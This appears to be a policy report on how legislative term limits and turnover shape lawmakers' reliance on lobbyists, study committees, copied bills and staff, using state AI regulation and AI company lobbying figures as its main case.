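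### How close the evidence comes to expertise

None of these studies tested expertise directly, which would mean asking new and experienced legislators what a bill does, what problems it might cause and why an earlier version failed, then comparing their answers. Most of them use years of service as a stand-in for knowledge and examine whether behavior changes when those years decline.

The closest thing to a direct assessment is a survey that asked legislative and executive staff, lobbyists, reporters and other observers how their state's legislature had changed over a decade. Niemi and Rulison quote a 2007 book by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi, which concluded that members under term limits are "less knowledgeable about both issues and process" and pay less attention to statewide needs. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the members' own account of a Burkean shift. Observers see daily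 work that voting records don't capture, but they have their own interests, and a lobbyist who spent years getting to know a committee chair may not think highly of the replacement.

Powell's survey provides less direct evidence. Majority party leaders lost most of their influence as soon as a state adopted limits, presumably because they could no longer promise rewards or threaten punishments far into the future. Committee chairs lost most of theirs later, when limits began to remove members. Powell takes this as a sign that members defer to chairs because of their knowledge, and stop when the knowledgeable chairs leave. The timing fits this explanation, but it shows only that colleagues valued the chairs' expertise, not that the expertise was sound.

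Years of service also don't measure what legislators learned before taking office, so these studies would count a new member who had spent ten years building AI systems as having no experience. After limits took effect, the California Assembly appointed a chiropractor to chair its health committee and attorneys to chair its judiciary committee, apparently to make up for short legislative careers. Relying on earlier careers may work better in some fields than in others. An assemblywoman who had tried hard to master state water policy told Cain and Kousser that she would "need ten years to learn enough to make a difference".

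## Whether lobbyists gain when experienced legislators leave

A lobbyist who has worked on water policy for twenty years can tell a new legislator much of what the legislator would need ten years to learn. The claim that lobbyists gain power as veteran legislators leave may mean that legislators consult lobbyists more often, that people in the capitol see lobbyists as more powerful, or that lobbyists get laws they otherwise wouldn't. More consultation need not change any law, because a legislator can ask for advice and ignore it.

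### How help becomes influence

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their job is to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that lobbyists mostly do neither, and instead give these allies a "legislative subsidy" of free research, drafting and political intelligence. This help lets legislators do more to advance the aims they already hold.

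Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on, and they have little influence on the issues they don't work on. A lobbyist covers a few issues and knows them well. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator from around 1960 who said lobbyists could tell him in half an hour "what it would take me hours to learn". Lobbyists can also count likely votes and warn legislators of an opponent's next move.

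Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist supplies a finished speech that saves the office ten hours. If its priorities stay the same, the office will put two of those hours into AI and eight into everything else. An office that spends 60 of its 100 hours on AI would put in six, so the same speech does three times as much for the lobbyist's cause there. This is why Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies.

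"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" argues that most lobbying works like a matching grant, because only the legislator can introduce a bill or bargain with colleagues, and her office has to do part of the work. Suppose her staff spends 20 hours on AI and 80 on everything else, and a lobbyist offers an hour of help for every hour they spend on AI. The office might move five hours over from other subjects, so AI would get 25 hours from the staff and 25 from the lobbyist, while everything else would get 75. The legislator has done nothing improper and has not changed her mind, but constituents who cared about the other subjects have lost some of her attention. Public interest groups can offer the same kind of help, and legislators welcome it even from groups with no campaign money, but groups that can afford lobbyists benefit most, and business does far more of the lobbying.

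The theory's implications for turnover are less clear. Free research should be worth more to a newcomer who knows little about the subject. But lobbyists also prefer allies who can get things done, such as committee leaders with good staff and control of the agenda, and term limits regularly remove those people. New members may also have weaker commitments. Hall and Deardorff give the example of a first-term representative who is an environmentalist by conviction but has no relevant committee seat. That member may put almost no effort into the issue, so a subsidy would achieve little.

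New legislators may be easier for lobbyists to persuade, since Hall and Deardorff think leaders and experienced members are the most likely to have settled views. They expect lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Those conditions could well be more common in a chamber with many new members and unfamiliar bills.

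### What a biased adviser can tell a legislator

A lobbyist who wants exactly what the legislator wants has no reason to mislead her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the facts but wants a somewhat different result than the decision-maker does. In the model, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Lecturers often teach the model with a simple case, as in slides from Columbia University. Suppose a legislator must decide how strict a testing rule for AI systems should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right answer is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Her loss is the square of her error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Her adviser lobbies for companies that sell testing services. He knows the right answer but always wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than that.

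If the legislator believed any exact figure he gave, he would add 0.1 to the truth. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on, so she cannot rely on exact figures. But he can credibly tell her whether the right answer is below or above 0.3. If he says "below", she chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and if he says "above", she chooses 0.65. When the right answer is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both of her choices. When it is lower he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. For a bias b, the cutoff c is the point at which the adviser is indifferent:

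c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.5 − 2b

Without advice, the legislator would choose 0.5, and her expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. The adviser's biased advice reduces it to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, a drop of more than 60%. A legislator who knew the subject herself would have no error.

A more biased adviser can convey less information. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so three ranges fit on the scale only if the bias is under 1/12.

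| Adviser's bias | The most he can credibly convey | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | below or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | below or above 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the cutoff reaches zero. The adviser would then want the legislator to believe "above" whatever the truth was, so she would learn nothing when he says it.

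The adviser in this model does not pull policy toward his own side on average, because the legislator allows for his bias. Her average choice is 0.5 with or without his advice. He benefits only because he, too, wants a rule that fits the facts. He could tilt the rule if she misjudged his bias. If she took him for a neutral expert and enacted whatever figure he named, the rule would be 0.1 too strict almost every time. Her expected squared error would be only about 0.01, compared with 0.031 when she allows for his bias, but every error would be in his favor. With a bias of 0.4, the same trust would raise the error to about 0.12, worse than having no advice.

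Much therefore depends on whether new legislators can tell how biased a lobbyist is. Hall and Deardorff think this is seldom difficult, because most groups state their positions publicly and a reputation for lying can ruin a lobbyist. Their argument is persuasive about which side a group is on, but less so about how much it will exaggerate a technical claim. Colleagues who have caught a lobbyist exaggerating can warn a newcomer, as long as they are still in the legislature. The newcomer can also consult lobbyists for the other side, if it has any. Lu (2017) extended the model to several advisers and found that it helps to consult advisers with small, opposite biases, although they still do not reveal the whole truth.

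### What turnover does to lobbyists' connections

There is also a good case that turnover hurts lobbyists. A lobbyist can use the same knowledge of water policy with each new committee chair, but has to build a new relationship with each one. Strickland and Crosson (2022) argue in *K Street on main* that access to legislators is the main thing many lobbyists sell. Because clients with all kinds of interests want access, a well-connected lobbyist can attract many of them. High turnover should make those connections less valuable and spread clients among more lobbyists. If clients mainly paid for expertise, turnover should have the opposite effect, because new legislators need more information.

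Strickland and Crosson tested this with state lists of registered lobbyists and their clients from 1986 to 2013. They treated two clients as linked if they shared a lobbyist, then divided the number of links by the number possible. For g clients and E links,

density = E / [g(g − 1)/2]

An extract from Alaska's list for 2000 has 20 clients and three of 190 possible links, a density of 0.016. A similar extract for 2020 has 18 clients and 11 of 153 possible links, a density of 0.072. Across the states, average density rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011.

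They then compared each state with itself over time, adjusting for national trends, staff spending, lobbying laws and other factors. When turnover rose by about ten percentage points, density fell by 0.0046. In a state with 100 clients and 248 links, that would remove about 23 links. Strickland and Crosson describe this as 23 lost contracts, which overstates the effect because one lost contract can remove several links. A lobbyist with ten clients creates 45 links, so losing one client removes nine.

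Term limits had a similar effect. Density was about 0.0053 lower in states with limits than in similar states without them, or between a sixth and a third of the national averages for 2011 and 1989. The result held up under several statistical methods, including one designed to account for limits taking effect in different years. This is fairly strong evidence that turnover disrupts the business of well-connected lobbyists, but not that lobbyists as a whole have less influence. A trade association that employs its own lobbyist could become more powerful without changing the density.

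Lobbyists shared by several clients tend to charge more and may neglect one client for another. Strickland and Crosson cite a 1996 count of 220 lobbyists registered for both tobacco and health care interests. *Why hospitals hire tobacco lobbyists* finds that groups hire lobbyists with apparent conflicts of interest more often when access costs more. If turnover makes exclusive access less valuable, groups with less money may find it easier to be heard.

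When a senator leaves Congress, former aides who have become lobbyists lose an average of more than $180,000 in revenue, according to research cited by Strickland and Crosson. In state legislatures, Strickland has found that a smaller proportion of former members become lobbyists where turnover is higher. Term limits produce more former legislators, but they also remove the colleagues whose friendship would make those people useful to clients. *Dozens of former Pa. lawmakers are now registered to lobby* (Caruso and White, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania, which has no term limits, had at least 48 former legislators registered to lobby in 2026, many of them representing industries they once helped to regulate.

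Interest groups seem to have expected to lose from term limits. According to the Cato Institute, most opposed limits, especially unions and large, heavily regulated companies. Cato favors limits, so it had reason to stress this, but Nebraska's bankers and chamber of commerce also supported letting legislators serve longer. Established groups may want to protect their connections, or may find experienced legislators easier to work with.

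### Whether legislators consult lobbyists more

Niemi and Rulison concluded that legislators with too little time to develop expertise have to rely more on lobbyists for policy information. They also found that term limits regularly break up relationships between lobbyists and legislators, that newcomers tend to be more suspicious of interest groups, and that lobbyists have to work harder to make their case. These findings are compatible, because a new legislator may ask lobbyists more questions but trust the answers less, roughly as the legislator in Crawford and Sobel's model should.

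Descriptions of daily work support this account. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* described California lobbyists tutoring legislators on the tax code and federal welfare funds in a year when 32 of the Assembly's 80 members were new. Strickland and Crosson report that veteran lobbyists in states with term limits have complained about educating one class of newcomers after another, which suggests that the extra contact is partly a burden on lobbyists. When a third of a chamber is new, lobbyists have to make many more introductory visits even if no legislator asks for help, so a rise in meetings wouldn't necessarily mean that legislators depend on them more.

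Michigan is a good place to look for dependence on lobbyists because its term limits were short and removed members in large groups. Strickland and Crosson list research there by Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues among the works that argue or find that legislators in high-turnover chambers know less about policy or procedure. This suggests that Michigan's members needed more help, but they could have turned to staff, agency officials or colleagues in the other chamber. To show a shift toward lobbyists, researchers would have to ask members whom they consulted on particular bills and compare the answers from before and after term limits.

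This evidence makes it likely that legislators under term limits get more of their information from lobbyists, but it does not show how much more. The increase is probably smaller where nonpartisan staff can answer the same questions.

### Whether people see lobbyists as stronger

The clearest evidence that lobbyists gained comes from *On the Outside Looking In* (Moncrief and Thompson, 2001), which surveyed lobbyists in five states with term limits. There was strong agreement that power had moved from the legislature to governors, agencies and interest groups. Opinions about the legislature's internal workings varied much more from state to state, partly with legislative professionalism.

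*Lobbyists' Views on Term Limits* (2001), a shorter article by Moncrief and Thompson, reported that limits had also changed the lobbyist's job. The Christian Science Monitor cites a 2001 study in the same journal, in which 74% of lobbyists said legislators knew less about issues than before term limits. Civil Beat, a Hawaii news outlet, gives figures that appear to come from the same survey. More than 60% of lobbyists thought interest groups in general had gained influence, but only about half thought their own group had.

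The difference between those last two figures suggests that some lobbyists were describing a general impression rather than their own success. They may have inferred that someone was filling the gap left by less knowledgeable members. Lobbyists also have mixed incentives when answering such questions, because seeming influential helps their business but boasting of controlling a legislature is awkward. The survey also came early. Before the 2000 elections, term limits had caused almost complete turnover in at least one chamber only in California and Maine. Some of what lobbyists noticed may have been the shock of the first departures.

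The 2002 national survey of legislators gave a different picture. Carey and colleagues concluded that term limits had strengthened governors and the bureaucracy, but did not list interest groups among the main winners. Carey, Niemi and Powell's earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, had found a similar shift in power toward governors and possibly legislative staff, according to the publisher's description.

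An anonymous summary of a 2003 draft of the survey paper, Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, lists interest groups among those whose position hardly changed. It says the same of bureaucrats, which conflicts with the published article, so it deserves little weight. Its criticism of the survey's design is more useful, because differences between the states that predate term limits could easily distort answers about lobbyists. For instance, voters who think lobbyists run the capitol may be more likely to adopt limits, and a comparison made years later could then make a cause of term limits look like an effect. Answers could also understate lobbyists' influence, since legislators may not like to admit it.

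Most lobbyists in the states surveyed thought interest groups had become stronger, but the evidence does not show that legislators generally agreed. In an endorsement of Kurtz, Cain and Niemi's *Institutional Change in American Politics*, the political scientist Bernard Grofman wrote that its contributors had not found legislators "completely captive to strong governors and interest groups", as the harshest critics had predicted. Lobbyists could still have gained considerable influence short of that. The contributors found the largest effects in the most professional legislatures.

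### Whether lobbyists change more laws

Campaign contributions are one measure of how much donors value a legislator. *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures* (Apollonio and La Raja, 2006) compares contributions to incumbents running for office in four states with term limits (Arizona, California, Florida and Maine) and four without (Iowa, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin). It uses one election before and one after the limits took effect in the first group, and two roughly comparable elections in each state in the second. It adjusts the contributions for inflation and the number of residents in each district.

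| Average contributions per 1,000 district residents, in 2002 dollars | With limits: before | With limits: after | No limits: earlier | No limits: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incumbents | $983 | $690 | $763 | $891 |
| Party leaders | $2,646 | $1,196 | $1,420 | $2,516 |
| Committee chairs | $1,138 | $660 | $794 | $899 |
| Other members | $839 | $693 | $724 | $790 |

Contributions fell in the states with term limits and rose in the others, and party leaders lost the most. After adjusting for party, the election calendar and other differences, Apollonio and La Raja estimated that term limits reduced contributions in lower chambers by $517 per 1,000 residents, or more than $200,000 for a member of the California Assembly. The estimated fall in upper chambers was $169, too small to distinguish from chance, which fits their view that experience and power move to the senate.

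Supporters of term limits call the drop in average contributions a natural campaign finance reform, and donors may have less influence over a member who takes less of their money. Apollonio and La Raja, however, assume that donors pay for policy favors, so contributions fall when individual legislators have less power to deliver them. They also expect the legislature as a whole to lose power to governors and agencies. According to an earlier study they cite, tobacco companies spent the same total before and after limits but divided it among more legislators. A lower average contribution can therefore mean that a donor has gained access to more legislators for the same money.

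Apollonio and La Raja also compared years much further apart in California (1986 and 2000) than in Florida (2000 and 2002). Hall and Deardorff question whether contributions buy votes, since most are small and go to legislators who already agree with the donor. One study they discuss estimated that farm groups needed only about $180 in extra contributions to win a vote on the 1985 farm bill, which is implausibly little. If contributions mainly show which legislators a group regards as allies, their size is a poor measure of the group's effect on the law.

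Drafting bills gives lobbyists a more direct way to shape the law. Civil Beat reports that in Kousser's book, lobbyists acknowledged writing more bills themselves after term limits. They can choose the definitions and exemptions, and a member without the relevant knowledge may not notice the effects of those choices. This could change a law even if the member fully supports its purpose. But some of those members would have passed much the same bill with a staff lawyer's help, so counting the bills lobbyists wrote would exaggerate their effect.

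Weaker committees help some lobbyists and hurt others. When committees block fewer bills, as California's did after term limits, groups that want new laws benefit. But many groups hire lobbyists to prevent new laws, and they lose an ally when a committee chair no longer blocks bills.

Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, notes that former legislators who lobby earn more and get favorable outcomes more often than other lobbyists. He used seven decades of state directories to compare how many clients the two groups attracted. Former legislators' advantage in attracting clients grew in most states, but more slowly where turnover rose or stayed high. This suggests that turnover limits one source of lobbying success. The evidence is indirect, however, because lobbyists with more clients don't necessarily win more often, and clients with strong cases may be the ones who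 can afford to hire former legislators.

None of these studies compares what interest groups asked for with what they got in similar legislatures with and without term limits. The evidence therefore does not show whether term limits bring laws closer to what lobbyists want. They could, particularly for technical provisions that few members can check. Limits may mainly change which lobbyists do well. A firm that sells introductions to powerful members could lose clients, while a trade association with good analysts could find more legislators willing to listen. A count of shared clients would record only the firm's loss.

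## Who supplies the text and the arguments for AI bills

Legislators can base an AI bill on another state's law. In 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy chatbots that work without a licensed professional. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, then introduced a bill modeled on the Illinois law, and legislators in Florida, Massachusetts and Ohio introduced similar ones, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26* (2025). Some of the pressure for chatbot laws came from families. *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* (Miller, 2025) reports that grieving parents suing AI companies have told their stories to legislators across the country.

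Families, reporters and study committees influence which problems legislators take up. A sponsor can draw wording from another state's law, from a model bill (text that an outside group writes for introduction in several states), or from colleagues elsewhere working on the same subject. Universities and nonprofits bring some of those colleagues together, and fellowships place AI specialists in congressional offices. Companies and trade associations write some model bills, but they also put a lot of effort into changing or stopping other people's bills.

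### What study committees tell legislators

Many states began by asking a committee to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. They scored each committee's treatment of benefits and risks separately in nine areas, such as health and education, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive discussion. The highest possible total for either in any area was therefore 36. Benefits scored 30 and risks 21 in government services, compared with 23 and 17 in health. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

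The researchers also compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | Committee reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
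| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because they chose the research documents for their focus on listing risks. Some of the committee reports were only five pages long, and most dated from 2023 or 2024, before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws. Besides considering risks, 11 of the 18 committees aimed to support economic growth, and ten were looking for ways to improve government services.

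Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the committees. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from government officials, Microsoft and Google. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry had a more central role than other outsiders in most of the committees, but they give a full count only for New Jersey's. A list of participants doesn't show whom a committee believed. Half of the committees warned that AI systems can work worse for some groups than for others, a point that software vendors have little reason to press.

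The reports gave legislators more arguments than text. Many recommendations used terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without defining them, and several committees mainly proposed more study or another committee. Oregon's committee was more useful to drafters because its job was to examine definitions that legislators could put into law. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research by Chinnu Parinandi and others, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This may be because states inclined to regulate are more likely to set up a committee. In *Making AI policy*, a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Grossmann says Parinandi also finds that party and institutional capacity affect which AI policies states adopt.

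### Stories and expert information

People who want a legislator's attention have to decide whether to send evidence or a story. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject. Working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators and invited them to a webinar on AI.

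Each legislator received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. The email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each of these came in two forms, one stressing economic and international competition and the other stressing social and ethical effects. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

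Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control, and expert information raised it about as much. The ethical emphasis worked as well as the competitive one in both parties. The 30% is relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of those who received a story would have.

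Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were also more likely to engage with the information, which suggests that legislators are more receptive to advice when the subject is new. But legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more than those with fewer, so free information seems to reach the best-equipped legislatures most easily, even though the others need it more.

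Schiff and Schiff think stories help legislators "get up to speed quickly", but their experiment did not measure learning. A click does not show that the reader learned anything, and the reader may have been a staff member. The result for states without AI laws also does not show how newly elected members respond, because veteran legislators may serve in those states too. The experiment does show that an adviser can get a legislative office's attention without technical evidence. A legislator who knows little about facial recognition may find the Williams case persuasive without knowing how common such errors are.

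### Bills copied from other states

California's frontier AI law requires developers to document how they manage the risks of their most powerful models, share that information with the public and enforcement authorities, and report on catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's law. By early 2026, legislators in six more states had introduced bills on the same subject, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the privacy profession's association, IAPP.

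| Bill | How it compares with the California and New York laws |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Reproduces California's text |
| Illinois SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Exempt what the attorney general learns about safety incidents from public records requests |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Adds a published plan for protecting children, and an outside auditor who reports on whether the developer follows its safety plans |
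| Nebraska LB 1083, Tennessee HB 1898, Utah HB 286 | Add transparency and reporting duties on protecting children |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Is closer to New York's original bill, and adds an outside auditor |

Copying saves a sponsor from drafting a bill, and it lets a company meet the same requirements in several states. But the sponsor also takes on choices that somebody else made. A Massachusetts legislator who copies the figure of 50 deaths hasn't heard the discussion that led to it, and may struggle to defend it in a hearing or to judge whether an amendment would do harm. The additions in some bills suggest that their sponsors did more than copy, but the sponsors could have taken these from one another, since bills in four states had similar provisions on children.

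Miller describes broad bills in Connecticut and Virginia as modeled on Colorado's 2024 law on AI in consequential decisions. Like Colorado's law, Virginia's HB 2094 would have required impact assessments and steps to avoid algorithmic bias. The legislature passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it as "burdensome". Connecticut's SB 2 started as a similarly broad bill. The state senate passed a version that kept mainly the transparency rules, Gluck and colleagues report, but it did not become law. Its sponsor, James Maroney, then planned a narrower bill on AI in employment decisions.

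Both states were considering these bills in 2025. Colorado postponed its own law that year and never put it into practice, so legislators elsewhere had copied a text with no record of how it worked. Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 2025. About 11% were high-risk AI bills of this general kind, and no state enacted a new law of that type that year.

### Groups of legislators who work on AI together

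Some of this exchange happens through organized groups such as the Multistate AI Working Group, which began in 2023 and included more than 200 legislators from 48 states. Miller reports that Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy hosts its successor, the State AI Policy Forum, which started work in 2025 to prepare for the 2026 legislative sessions.

The group's two hundred legislators are less than 3% of the national total, or about four from each participating state. A state could lose much of its connection to the group when one or two members leave office. But the group also keeps some knowledge outside any single chamber, so a newcomer can ask a colleague in another state why a definition failed there, which written drafts would not explain.

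Miller names the forum's host but not its funders. The funders' identity matters because anyone who helps shape a shared draft could affect the law in many states at once. Gluck and colleagues describe criticism of the broad bills themselves. Industry and free-market advocates warned that the bills would stifle innovation, and critics compared them with the European Union's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that the Colorado and Virginia measures were much narrower, and that shared definitions and structure made the resemblance look closer than it was. Resemblance to European law seems to have mattered less when the rules applied only to government. Texas and Montana, both led by Republicans, limited their own agencies' use of AI in ways similar to the European list of prohibited practices.

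Opponents of state regulation also complain that states are creating a patchwork of conflicting rules. Cooperation between legislators is a reasonable answer, since shared text makes laws more alike, as New York's amendment did. But shared text also makes it easier for several states to adopt the same mistake.

### Model bills from business groups

The best evidence on who uses ready-made text comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that promotes pro-business laws. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that its members included about 2,000 state legislators, who paid $50 a year, and several hundred companies, which paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Legislators and companies drafted model bills together on task forces, although ALEC's policy director acknowledged that outside companies and lawyers wrote most of them.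 ALEC claimed that states introduced 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009 and enacted 115, or 14%.

Besides supplying bill text, ALEC provided expert witnesses for hearings, ran orientations for newly elected members, and answered legislators' research requests, sometimes within hours. A well-funded legislature would get much of this help from its own staff. ALEC made no campaign contributions, so its influence must have come from something else.

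Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC documents from 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. ALEC's bills were more likely to become law in states where legislators had fewer resources and spent less time on legislation and more on activities such as campaigning. They were also more likely to pass where conservatives governed and where legislators regarded business, rather than labor, as their constituency. Republicans and conservatives were much more likely to sponsor the bills, as were junior members without leadership posts. This fits the idea of a legislative subsidy, in which outside groups help legislators who already share their aims.

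The results give some reason to expect turnover to increase the use of model bills, since it leaves a chamber with more junior members. But Hertel-Fernandez attributes these members' use of model bills to having less access to staff and other resources, which is different from being inexperienced. Under term limits, a member may become a committee chair after only a few years and gain staff with the post. That chair would need model bills less than an equally experienced backbencher if members use them for lack of help, but just as much if they use them for lack of experience. Good staffing would reduce reliance on model bills in either case, though probably by more if lack of help is the reason.

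The 2002 national survey found that legislators in states with term limits spent less time on constituents and no more time campaigning than legislators elsewhere. If they spent the saved time on legislation, term limits could even ease the shortage of time that was one of the conditions in which ALEC did well.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to AI. Google and Facebook announced that they would stop working with ALEC shortly before Hertel-Fernandez (2014) summarized the research in *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity*. Democrats introduced more than three-quarters of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, so most sponsors were not ALEC's usual allies. However, Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that became law, and their bills often dealt with liability protections. Business groups may have more influence on the text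 of AI laws than the Democrats' share of introduced bills suggests.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

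Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It passed $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). According to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026), Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

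Some analysts total the disclosures differently from others. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined and puts Nvidia below Anthropic, which suggests a much lower total. Combining figures from different analysts would therefore not give a reliable trend.

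The table compares what companies spent on lobbying in California in 2025, the most recent year with full figures, with what the same companies spent on federal lobbying. The state figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), and the federal figures come from Axios and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | California lobbying, 2025 |
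|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | at least $4.6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | more than $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | more than $200,000 |

OpenAI spent more than $155,000 in California. The developers best known for frontier models spent far less there than the older technology companies, even in the year the state passed its frontier AI law. TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy. That was about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying, but less than a twentieth of Meta's total.

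A widely quoted figure of $39 million for the technology industry in California combines lobbying with campaign contributions, donations to nonprofits at officials' request, and spending by cryptocurrency companies. Election money has since grown. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in California's 2026 legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). Nationally, AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

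A company's lobbying total is better evidence of how much it thinks is at stake than of what its lobbying achieves. Google spent $10 million on lobbying in California in 2024, when it was fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism, and about a third as much in 2025. Its influence may have fallen, or it may have found the 2025 bills easier to accept. The totals also cover many subjects. Anthropic's federal lobbying included defense procurement and AI in health care, which have little to do with the wording of a safety bill. AI companies also lobby for different outcomes, because some favor more oversight than others.

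Money can also have effects that don't appear in lobbying records. Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, told CalMatters that even legislators who have received no money worry that a company will fund a campaign against them. In late 2025 Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, as the first candidate it would try to defeat. This may have discouraged other legislators, but the evidence would be mostly bills that nobody introduced. Sean McMorris of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, argued that wealthy interests buy some influence even when they lose. He may be right, but the companies' defeats can't be used to test his claim.

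### States with and without term limits

Hertel-Fernandez, Schiff and Schiff, and Migineishvili and colleagues did not set out to test whether term limits change who supplies AI bills. The ALEC data come from 1995, the year before limits began to remove state legislators. Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators in every state, so their records could show whether legislators in states with term limits were more receptive, but their summary compares legislatures only by capacity, party and earlier AI laws. A later survey in Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* reached 129 legislators in 44 states, too few to compare states with and without limits reliably.

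A rough count shows no clear difference between states with and without term limits. Five of the 16 states with term limits had published an AI committee report, compared with 13 of the other 34. Of the eleven states mentioned above where legislators borrowed from another state's AI law or followed its approach, four have term limits (Florida, Michigan, Nebraska and Ohio) and seven do not. Those are a quarter of the states with limits and about a fifth of the states without. Analysts and reporters picked these cases of borrowing as examples, so even a larger gap would mean little without a search of all the bills.

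California and Colorado both have term limits, yet they produced two of the AI bill texts that other states copied most visibly. This suggests that term limits don't necessarily leave legislators unable to write their own AI bills, though California's large professional staff may help explain how it produced its text. Massachusetts, which copied California's text, has no term limits, so a legislator there could eventually have more years of experience with that text than anyone still in California's legislature.

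## Legislative staff and technology assessment offices

A legislator who suspects a lobbyist of exaggerating can check the claim with the legislature's own staff. How much the staff can help depends on their number, their knowledge of AI, and whether they stay in their jobs longer than legislators do.

### Who works for whom

Personal staff work for one member. They answer constituents, manage the calendar, read bills and advise the member on how to vote. Each aide usually covers several subjects, so the one responsible for AI may also handle energy and veterans' issues. Committee staff work for the chair or for the senior member of the minority party. They plan hearings, find witnesses and negotiate the wording of bills, and they can specialize in their committee's subjects. Nonpartisan staff serve the whole legislature. They include the lawyers who draft bills, the analysts who estimate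 costs and, in some states, evaluators who check whether programs work.

When a member leaves, their personal staff usually lose their jobs, though another member may hire them. A new committee chair can bring in new committee staff. Nonpartisan staff normally stay on even when the majority changes, so they are the most likely to remember why a bill failed six years earlier.

Utah's legislature has four central nonpartisan agencies, nonpartisan staff for its chambers, and separate staff for leaders and party caucuses, according to slides by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff. Even specialized offices are fairly small. Utah's budget office has 15 analysts, Arizona's has 17 and Wisconsin's has 25.

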